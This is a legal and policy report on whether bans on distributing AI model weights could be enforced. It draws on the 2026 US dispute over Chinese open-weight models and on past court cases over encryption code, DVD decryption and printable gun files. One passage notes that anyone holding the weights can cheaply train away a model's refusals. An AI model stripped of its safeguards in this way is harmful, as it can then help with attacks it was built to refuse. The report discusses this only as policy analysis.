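# Legal Enforceability of Bans on Distributing AI Model Weights

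## What would a ban on distributing model weights forbid, and whom would it bind?

A weight ban is a law that forbids distributing some or all of the files that make up a trained AI model, or allows it only with official permission. The United States had no such general ban in early December 2026, although its government had argued over one that summer. Whether a government could enforce a weight ban depends a good deal on what the law forbids and who breaks it.

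### The files and how they spread

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by an agency of the US Commerce Department, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output for a given input. During training, software adjusts the weights as the model processes a huge number of examples. The working model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the design that determines how the numbers combine.

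Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions over the internet, while others publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence imposes many conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, and notes that courts have not tested many of the conditions that developers attach to weights.

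Even a very large model's weights can be downloaded at home. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the files at 1.56 terabytes when Moonshot released them on 27 July 2026. They fit on a two-terabyte drive, and downloading them over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about a day and a half. Running the model is much harder, because a consumer graphics card has only a few tens of gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to use a model this large will rent machines from a data centre, which is why NTIA thought legal demands such as takedown requests would work better against large models than small ones.

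Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a website that hosts model files for download). The model's information card, *Kimi K3*, offers the full weights for research, deployment and further innovation. Another site can host the same files as a mirror. A hub can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can still pass them on by other means, such as BitTorrent. In this file-sharing system, downloaders send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. The French company Mistral used BitTorrent to publish its model Mixtral 8x7B. Many copies are also on private drives, known only to their owners.

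People also make new models, called derivatives, from existing weights by training them further, merging several models or compressing them. After K3's release, a third party put *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* on Hugging Face, a version that stores the numbers with less precision to save memory. Other derivatives end up inside products. PBS reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on an open model from Moonshot.

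### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot opened K3 as an online service on 16 July, eleven days before it published the weights. The model came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and officials in Washington again began to talk about restricting Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the administration had drafted several measures the year before that would have amounted to a ban, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of them.

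On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, training it on the outputs of a model from the American company Anthropic. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned of sanctions (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, listed the options under discussion as sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models.

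Industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published and about 270 companies and organisations signed. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, as well as Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wanted mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

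The administration then drew back. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's new testing framework was voluntary and disclaimed any restriction on open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese lab on its export blacklist over distillation. In November officials were considering a much milder rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described it as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions. At least one bill before Congress aimed to promote American open models. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo, a release that a general ban would have stopped or made subject to permission.

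### The arguments for and against restriction

The case for restriction starts from the fact that nobody can undo a release. If a company discovers that its closed model helps people break into banks, it can change the model or switch it off, but it can do neither once the weights are public. The industry letter explicitly concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

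The other argument for a ban is that safeguards can be removed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at about the level of an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees' Republican chairmen were writing against Chinese models in particular, but the argument applies to models from any country.

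Opponents say a ban would do a lot of harm without addressing the problems behind it. The letter's signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, that the resulting competition lowers prices, and that outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws. They add that people who defend computer systems need models as good as the attackers'. A writer for Brookings expects bans to discourage innovation and provoke retaliation from other countries. Stout objects that the government's complaint against Moonshot concerned fraudulent accounts and export-controlled chips, and that a ban on weights would address neither. Amodei takes the dangers of open weights more seriously than the signatories do, but he still thought it useless to forbid American businesses to use them, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US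 businesses."

Almost everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. Many signatories make their money from chips, cloud services or products that run on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But their main disagreement is over whether wide access to a capability helps defenders more than attackers, which is an empirical question. The letter's position looks fairly strong for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. It looks weaker for biology, where Amodei gives the example of a virus that an attacker could make quickly while a defence against it would take years. If that is right, the answer depends on the danger, and it would be better to ban models with a specific, tested dangerous ability than open weights as a category. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence could not settle whether restrictions were warranted, but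 Zhipu's model is the sort of evidence it lacked.

### Five acts a law could forbid

"Banning open weights" can mean banning quite different acts. The table lists five, with Kimi K3 as the example.

| Act | Whom a ban on it would bind | In the case of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | The developer, or whoever leaks the file | Moonshot AI |
| Re-distribution | Anyone who passes on weights that are already public | People who re-upload the files, share a torrent or post a compressed version |
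| Hosting | Model hubs and other sites that store the file for download | Hugging Face, and any site that mirrors the files |
| Possession | Anyone who keeps a copy | An unknown number of companies and individuals |
| Use | Anyone who runs the model, for themselves or for customers | The seven providers that Willison found selling access on the day of release, and anyone running a private copy |

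Only the first three are distribution. A law against possession or use is broader, and governments are tempted by it when they cannot reach the distributor. The United States was in roughly this position in July 2026. Moonshot was in Beijing, so most of the discussion in Washington was about American companies that host or use Chinese models. The Chinese government could bind Moonshot directly, and Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it was considering export restrictions of its own.

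A ban on first publication that binds only American developers would have kept Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model on 3 December 2026, off the internet, but not Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on that date Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model overall, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, while Ergo was 177 days behind.

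Derivative models make the acts harder to tell apart. Whoever posted the compressed K3 was redistributing Moonshot's model, but was also the first to publish that particular file. If a law named only "Kimi K3", people could argue over whether it covered the compressed version. Extending the law to everything made from K3 would bind people who don't know where their model came from.

### Four forms a ban could take

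One form is a licence requirement before release. The developer submits the model, an official or approved tester examines it, and the developer can publish it only after getting permission. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in Just Security, suggests a similar rule, under which all models would have to pass safety tests before they could enter the market. A licence requirement can amount to a ban if developers can't meet its conditions. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have imposed duties that continue after release, which no developer can carry out on copies it doesn't control. The same paper points out that governments have in the past targeted narrow categories of open-source code, such as strong encryption, but have never come close to outlawing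 open-source software in general.

An export control restricts the transfer of technology to foreign countries or to particular foreigners. In 2026, officials most often discussed using the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign parties to whom Americans may not supply certain goods, software or technology without a licence. Axios described a listing as a way to cut off American access to the Chinese labs' models. Stout, however, reads the law as restricting what Americans send to a listed company, without preventing them from downloading a file that the company has made public. Zhipu's case is at least consistent with his reading, since its weights were on the internet while the company was on the list.

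A criminal offence punishes distribution after it has happened. Congress could, for instance, make it a crime for an individual or a company to upload any model on an official list. The prosecutor would have to prove what the accused did and, in most versions of the offence, what the accused knew. Knowledge could be the hardest part to prove against someone who re-uploads a renamed derivative of a listed model.

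The last form is a duty on hosts, which makes a hub or cloud company responsible for the models it stores or runs. In 2025 the White House considered a draft executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Nobody can honestly guarantee the security of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so a cautious legal department would probably have treated the order as a ban.

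### Free speech, in outline

If courts treat the publication of weights as speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits all of these forms, but to different degrees. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops publication beforehand, such as a town's requirement that the local newspaper clear each article with the mayor. A libel suit over an article already in print is not a prior restraint, because it punishes publication afterwards. Strict scrutiny is the hardest constitutional test to pass. It requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A rule that allows garden signs about lost cats but not about elections would face strict scrutiny because it depends on what the sign says. Intermediate scrutiny is milder and requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A limit on loudspeakers in a park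 after ten at night would normally pass this test if it applied regardless of what the speaker was talking about.

### What "enforceable" means

In July 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. That may be true, but "enforce" covers at least four separate questions:

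- Is the law valid, or would a court strike it down?
- Does it reach the person, or is that person in a country that will not cooperate?
- Can the authorities detect the act, and prove who did it and with what knowledge?
- Does enforcement change behaviour, or does the file circulate much as before?

A ban can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Moonshot announced its publication of K3, so detecting it took no effort, but an American court has little power over a company in Beijing. An American court can easily exercise power over someone in Ohio who copies the file onto a drive for a friend, but the authorities will almost certainly never learn of the copy. A hub with offices in the United States and a public download page is both easy to detect and subject to American courts.

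Companies that use the models are mostly in the same position as the hub. Two House committees requested and received documents and briefings on how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere were using Chinese models, although they also found that much of the use across the economy was hard to track. The November disclosure plan assumed that a company with customers and a reputation would change course just because it had to name its model publicly. The prediction that enforcement would be nearly impossible therefore applies less well to large companies than to private copies.

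## What did the court cases over exporting encryption code decide?

Until 2000, US export rules required a licence to post strong encryption code on the internet. Such code scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Three people sued the government over these rules, and prosecutors investigated a fourth. Groups that oppose export controls on weights now cite the resulting decisions to argue that publishing code is protected speech. The decisions partly support this view, but the courts settled much less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests, and the government dropped most of the rules before any court had issued a final ruling against them.

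### Why the rules treated encryption as a weapon

For decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and their armed forces, so the State Department put all of it on the Munitions List, which also covers tanks and body armour. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to keep control when academics began publishing on encryption in the 1970s. The agency hoped an expert committee would recommend legal limits on research. The committee proposed only that authors submit their papers voluntarily, so officials turned to export rules to limit the use of encryption instead.

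This worked well against companies. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building two versions of a product was expensive, so companies usually sold the same weak encryption at home that they exported. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve certain products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, and a personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month.

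A programmer who wanted to post code online could first ask the State Department whether the Munitions List covered it. If it did, the programmer needed a licence. Officials treated posting on a public site as an export because people abroad could download the file. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in one of the lawsuits, noted that anyone who published without a licence risked seizure of the material and criminal charges.

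In December 1996 the Commerce Department took over regulating encryption exports and kept much the same policy. Its rules expressly defined posting encryption software online as an export, unless the person took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with "national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision. The exceptions for other publicly available software did not cover encryption software, but printed code was exempt.

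### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. On 5 June 1991 he sent it to two friends to put online. One of them posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, with the tag "US only". In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) admitted he had thought the tag controlled where the posting went, when it did very little. PGP soon turned up in London and Moscow. According to Reason's *Technology* (1994), customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993, and he learned that he was the main target of a federal grand jury.

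Zimmermann faced a possible sentence of 51 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, but couldn't say so during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent.

In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone. They gave no reason and, as IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reported, warned people not to infer any policy from the decision. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested in *News Release* that his client might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a court would rule that posting on an American site is not an export or that the export law was unconstitutional. No judge ruled on anything, so the case is not a precedent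 for either side. The investigation failed as enforcement, because it produced no charges in three years, and Zimmermann believed that the publicity had made PGP more popular.

### Karn and the floppy disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department whether export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains pages of working source code. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, which other software converts into object code, the form a computer runs. The department said the book was not covered. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same source code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. According to the case archive kept by EFF, a digital-rights group, the department's reason was that each listing on the disk was in its own file and a user could easily turn it into a running program.

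Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the list. Karn could still bring his free-speech claim, and Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the code. He found that the government objected to what the disk would let foreign intelligence targets do, not to any idea on it. He therefore applied a form of intermediate scrutiny that the Supreme Court had developed in a case about burning draft cards, and found that the rule satisfied it.

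Karn had argued that the restriction was pointless because people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this, writing that whether the spread of encryption would harm the country was a foreign policy judgement for the President to make. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

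An appeals court sent Karn's case back in 1997 because the export rules had changed, and it did not rule on free speech. After the rules changed again in 2000, Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) called this less satisfying than winning, but said that for practical purposes he had got everything he wanted.

Others had already used the exemption for print to export software. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, explained that because the State Department had cleared Schneier's book, he would print the whole source code of PGP as a book too, and readers could scan it back into a computer. MIT Press published it in a typeface chosen for easy scanning, and the government did not challenge it. In 1997, activists used the same tactic on a larger scale, taking PGP 5.0 to Norway as 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code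 (Irish Times, *Publish and be scanned*). The scanned code went up on a University of Oslo website that August, according to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997). By then a copy exported without permission was already on a Dutch server, so the scanning only added a copy with a better claim to be legal.

### Bernstein and the licence without safeguards

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four printed pages. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, and he wanted partly to make a political point by showing how easily someone could build encryption from a hash function. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told him that he needed a licence to export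 the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued in 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court ruled for Bernstein twice, against the State Department's rules in December 1996 and against the Commerce Department rules that replaced them in August 1997. The government appealed. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her second ruling by two votes to one.

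Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to check it. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a computer. Fletcher replied that programmers also write it for other people to read, and that a text does not lose all protection because a machine can use it. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not give the government the power to license speech.

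This made the rule a prior restraint, but it failed because of how its licensing worked. The Supreme Court had long required a permit system for speech to have a short, fixed deadline and prompt court review. The encryption rules had neither, and their standard of national security and foreign policy interests gave officials almost no guidance on when to refuse a license. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. The panel did not decide whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied, or whether object code deserves the same protection. It also noted that prior restraints can be lawful where publication would directly and immediately imperil national security, which the government had not argued.

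Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, writing that exporting encryption code is closer to conduct than to speech because most people who download it want to use it and very few want to discuss it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but not that they were invalid for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the second vote for Bernstein, acknowledged that Nelson's view was valid and suggested that the case might be suitable for Supreme Court review.

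The opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its rules first, and in April 2000 the appeals court returned the case to Judge Patel (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016).

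Bernstein continued his suit, arguing that even the new rules were too burdensome for researchers. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer assured the court that the government would not enforce several parts of them, and in 2003 Patel dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quoted her as saying that he could return if there was "a concrete threat of enforcement".

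### Junger and the function of code

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its rules covered four of his five programs. He could export the printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it included the controlled software. He sued, and a district judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption source code is mainly a functional device.

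In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed the lower court's decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Courts still consider what the code does when it runs, but at a later stage, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

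The judges pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would directly reduce them. They accepted that national security can outweigh free speech but said they could not tell from the record whether it did here. They did not strike down the rules, which had changed during the appeal, and sent the case back to the district court to consider the new version, starting with whether Junger could challenge it at all.

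### How the rules loosened

These were the main changes, according to Diffie and Landau and the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002), a brief from the last stage of Bernstein's case.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over most encryption exports and keeps largely the same licensing policy |
| 1997 and 1998 | Companies can export products with 56-bit keys quite freely if they promise to develop systems with key recovery, which would give the authorities a way to obtain keys |
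| September 1998 | Export of products with keys of up to 56 bits becomes easier |
| January 2000 | Key length mostly stops mattering, widely sold products need only a one-time review, and public source code needs only a notice |
| October 2000 | Object code compiled from public source code gets the same treatment |
| June 2002 | A single exception covers all public source code, commercial or not |

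Under the 2002 rule, someone posting encryption source code had to email the government the web address, or send a copy of the software, by the time it went online, but didn't need approval. Exports to certain countries remained illegal, though posting code on the internet did not by itself count as knowingly sending it there. The Justice Department said the notice gave the government some idea of what encryption it might meet when gathering intelligence. Diffie and Landau doubted that the notice was much use, since intelligence agencies presumably watch the web anyway, and thought that requiring it might still be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

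### Did "code is speech" defeat the controls?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads the panel's opinion in Bernstein's case as making only the narrow point that something can be code and still be speech. EFF, which represented Bernstein, has described the case as establishing code as speech and changing the export rules, but the first of those claims is too strong. Rozenshtein also notes that the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have cited it, including in *Corley*, a 2001 case about code for unlocking DVDs. In 2002, the Justice Department complained that Bernstein was relying on a decision "that no longer exists".

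That leaves *Junger*, which *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) called the leading case on cryptography rights once Bernstein's ended. It binds the federal courts in Ohio and three other states. The Supreme Court never heard any of these cases, and no appeals court decided whether publishing object code is speech, although Judge Patel suggested in 1996 that it was. No court ruled on whether the kind of posting in Zimmermann's case was a criminal export. Patel's 1997 order against the Commerce Department's rules had no practical effect, because it was on hold during the appeal and the government rewrote the rules before the appeal ended.

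Litigation may still have pushed the government to change its policy. The January 2000 rules removed the licence that Bernstein had objected to, and Diffie and Landau write that the government saw a danger that the Supreme Court would strike down its controls on source code. The timing also fits, as Vice President Al Gore announced the change on 16 September 1999, four months after the panel's decision.

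But fear of the courts does not explain how far the government went. It could have kept the licence and met the panel's main objections by adding a clear standard, a firm deadline and a right to go to court. Instead it went further and freed most mass-market products, which none of the three lawsuits was about. The Justice Department said the earlier move to the Commerce Department was not a response to Patel's first ruling, because the President had announced it three weeks before she ruled.

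Commercial pressure accounts for more of the change. By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a full House vote. The administration avoided losing control of the rules to Congress by changing them itself. Gore was running for President and needed support in Silicon Valley, where the policy was unpopular. The military also had reason to want looser rules. It hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and manufacturers were unlikely to build strong security into products they couldn't export.

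The third explanation is that encryption was already widely available abroad, and by itself it seems the weakest. Karn's code had been on foreign websites for years while the government went on defending the controls. Availability started to matter when foreign companies could win customers from American ones. In June 2000 European governments announced that they would drop most of their own controls, and in July the United States responded by dropping licence requirements for exports to the same countries. Open-source software also made exports harder to control, because programmers around the world were writing it and often no manufacturer could be held responsible.

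So commercial pressure was probably the main reason the government loosened the export rules, with litigation helping to explain why it treated published source code so generously. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, and may have given industry too much of the credit. But the bill in Congress and the European changes are on the public record, and they support the same conclusion.

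### What carries over to model weights

If courts treat weights as speech, a release licence with a vague standard, no deadline and no appeal would have the faults the Ninth Circuit panel found. A legislature could avoid them fairly easily by writing a better procedure. *Junger* suggests that the government would also need evidence of real harm. But a judge who took Richey's approach might refuse to consider the argument that an American ban is pointless when the same file is on a server in Beijing.

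The difference between companies and individuals also applies to model weights, and it does not depend on what the First Amendment covers. For years the export rules kept strong encryption out of products sold by companies with foreign customers to lose, while a free program that Zimmermann gave to two friends spread worldwide. Model hubs and cloud providers in 2026 are much like those companies, and someone sharing a torrent is much like Zimmermann's friends.

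The panel's reasoning about source code is harder to apply to weights. It rested on undisputed evidence that cryptographers write source code to explain their ideas to each other, and Snuffle could not run in the form Bernstein submitted. Nobody writes weights by hand, and whether they are close enough to source code is a separate question. The printed-book tactic is also impractical for a large model. PGP 5.0 took 6,000 pages, while the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 2.8 billion pages at a thousand numbers per page.

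Encryption was also easy to recreate. A competent programmer abroad could read about a method in Schneier's book and write a working version, but rebuilding a leading AI model from a description takes a great deal of data and computing power. A ban on first publication could therefore hold back a model for longer than the export rules held back an algorithm, but only until another developer, perhaps in another country, published something as good.

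## What happened when courts and legislatures banned other kinds of files?

The encryption cases ended before any court had to decide whether a carefully drafted ban on publishing code would stand. In later disputes over DVD software, printable guns and cryptocurrency privacy tools, judges upheld some restrictions and threw out others, but people could still get the files afterwards in every case.

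### DVD decryption and the Corley case

Film studios scramble the films on DVDs and license player manufacturers to unscramble them. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a small program that removed the scrambling.

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans offering the public a tool designed mainly to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, even if no one ever uses it to copy a film. Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted one such program, DeCSS, on the magazine's website, and eight film studios sued him. The trial judge ordered him to take the program down while the case went on. He did, but he then linked to other sites that had it, nearly 500 of them by July 2000.

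The judge, Lewis Kaplan, then permanently barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The Second Circuit (2001), the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, upheld the order. It accepted that both source code and object code are speech, since a trained programmer can learn something from either. But DeCSS could also make a computer unscramble a DVD, and the Act applied to it only because of that function. A law aimed at what a program does, rather than at any idea in it, has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, and the Second Circuit held that the Act passed.

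Links were a harder question, because a general ban on linking to illegal material could deter people from linking to anything that might be illegal. Kaplan therefore set a narrow test. The studios had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the person who posted the link knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was illegal, and kept the link up in order to spread it. Corley had openly called his list of links civil disobedience, so he met all three conditions.

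Corley's side also argued that an order against one website was pointless when hundreds of others had the file. Kaplan replied that accepting this argument would encourage people to copy a banned file quickly to make it legal. A court would probably give a similar answer to anyone who re-uploads banned model weights and argues that they are already widely available.

The Act also imposes criminal penalties on people who break it wilfully and for profit. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes the case of Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer charged under the same rule as Corley. His Moscow employer sold a program he had worked on, which removed restrictions from electronic books. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him in return for his testimony, and in December 2002 a jury acquitted the employer.

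### Bunner and the secret that everyone knew

Andrew Bunner posted the same program on his own site in October 1999. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the scrambling system, sued him in California under trade-secret law, which protects valuable business information as long as its owner keeps it secret. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Free Speech Challenge to Trade Secret Injunction Rejected in California DeCSS Case* (2003), the trial court ordered Bunner not to post DeCSS but refused to bar him from linking to it.

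Bunner argued that the order violated his right to free speech. In August 2003 the California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the order was content-neutral and was not a prior restraint. It sent the case back to a lower appeals court to check whether the association had a trade secret to protect.

In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found that the evidence had never justified the order against Bunner, because the code had probably stopped being a secret by the time the association asked for an injunction. Bunner won largely because so many other people had also posted the program. A summary by DWW explains that the first posting did not destroy the secret by itself, but the rapid copying onto other sites did.

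Both cases involved the same program, but Corley lost and Bunner won because the two laws protect different things. Trade secret protection ends once enough people know the secret, while the 1998 Act applies however many copies exist. A legislature drafting a weight ban would want to model it on the Act, since a rule that depended on secrecy would lapse soon after a leak.

Neither result did much to limit the file's availability. PBS (2003) reported that Johansen's release had made DeCSS widely available around the world, and that a Norwegian court had cleared him of piracy charges in January 2003. The Act worked much better against companies. 321 Studios, a Missouri firm that sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops, closed in August 2004 after courts ordered it to stop.

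### Printable guns and the State Department

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns at home. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a 3D-printable, single-shot plastic pistol. The gun has no serial number, so police can't trace it.

In May 2013, days after the Liberator files went online, the State Department told the company to remove them. It relied on the same export rules it had once used against encryption code. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

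The company sued in 2015 and asked the courts to suspend the rules while the case continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and two other states, refused by two votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. They reasoned that wrongly delaying publication would do less lasting harm than wrongly allowing it, because the company could still publish later, while files put online would stay there for good. Supporters of weight bans make the same argument about irreversibility, and in this case it was enough to keep a restriction in force for years without a ruling on the First Amendment.

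In 2018 the government settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let the company publish its gun files and paying part of its legal costs. The company put the files back up in late July, but a group of states had sued to block the settlement, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it on 31 July. He objected to how the State Department had changed its rules and did not rule on whether Americans have a right to post gun files. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, recounts that the company's legal fights moved to the states after the settlement.

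### New Jersey's criminal law

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general wrote to Defense Distributed, threatening to sue unless it stopped publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company says he also urged its internet providers to drop it. That November, the state legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. The law's definition of distribution includes displaying a file or making it available online for free. A violation is a second-degree crime, which in New Jersey normally means five to ten years in prison.

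Defense Distributed stopped offering downloads and for several months mailed the files to customers on USB drives instead. When it went back online in 2020, it screened out people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence and everyone outside the United States. So the law changed the conduct of a company that exists to promote gun rights, apparently without a prosecution, since the Third Circuit's long history of the dispute in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) mentions none.

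Most of that history concerns which court should hear the company's challenge. A Texas judge sent the case to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that he should not have sent it and had him ask for it back, but the New Jersey court repeatedly refused. More than seven years passed between the first lawsuit and an appeals court's ruling on the speech claim.

In that ruling, issued on 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, dismissed the challenge. It agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges may not assume it does. Anyone who claims protection has to show that the law restricts a use of the code that communicates ideas. If the code is purely functional, the First Amendment does not apply, and the government does not have to satisfy even intermediate scrutiny.

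To decide this, a court looks at several things together:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in practice
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- whether its purpose is to do a job, to express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything

This departs from *Junger*, the encryption case in which the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score. Judge Cheryl Krause answered that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task without conveying a message. She noted that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one, but the Constitution does not protect the robbery. She thought code was more like aeronautical charts, which contain a lot of information but which courts have treated as tools, like a compass.

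The panel also rejected the argument that "may be used" was too vague for anyone to know what the law prohibited. The statute covers only certain kinds of digital files, and only if they can make a printer produce a gun or gun part. Whether a given file can do so may be hard to prove, but it is a factual question that a jury can answer.

The decision is narrow because the company lost on how it had written its complaint. The complaint grouped design files with plain-text notes about gun law, which the statute does not cover, and did not explain what the technical files did or expressed. The trial judge offered the company a chance to add this, and it declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they are. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interpreted the ruling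 as improving technology companies' chances of protection, since it confirmed that some code qualifies.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Third and Sixth Circuits now openly disagree. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). Such a request usually means that at least one justice is interested. The state filed its brief on 25 November, and the Court had not yet said whether it would hear the case.

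### California sues the distributors

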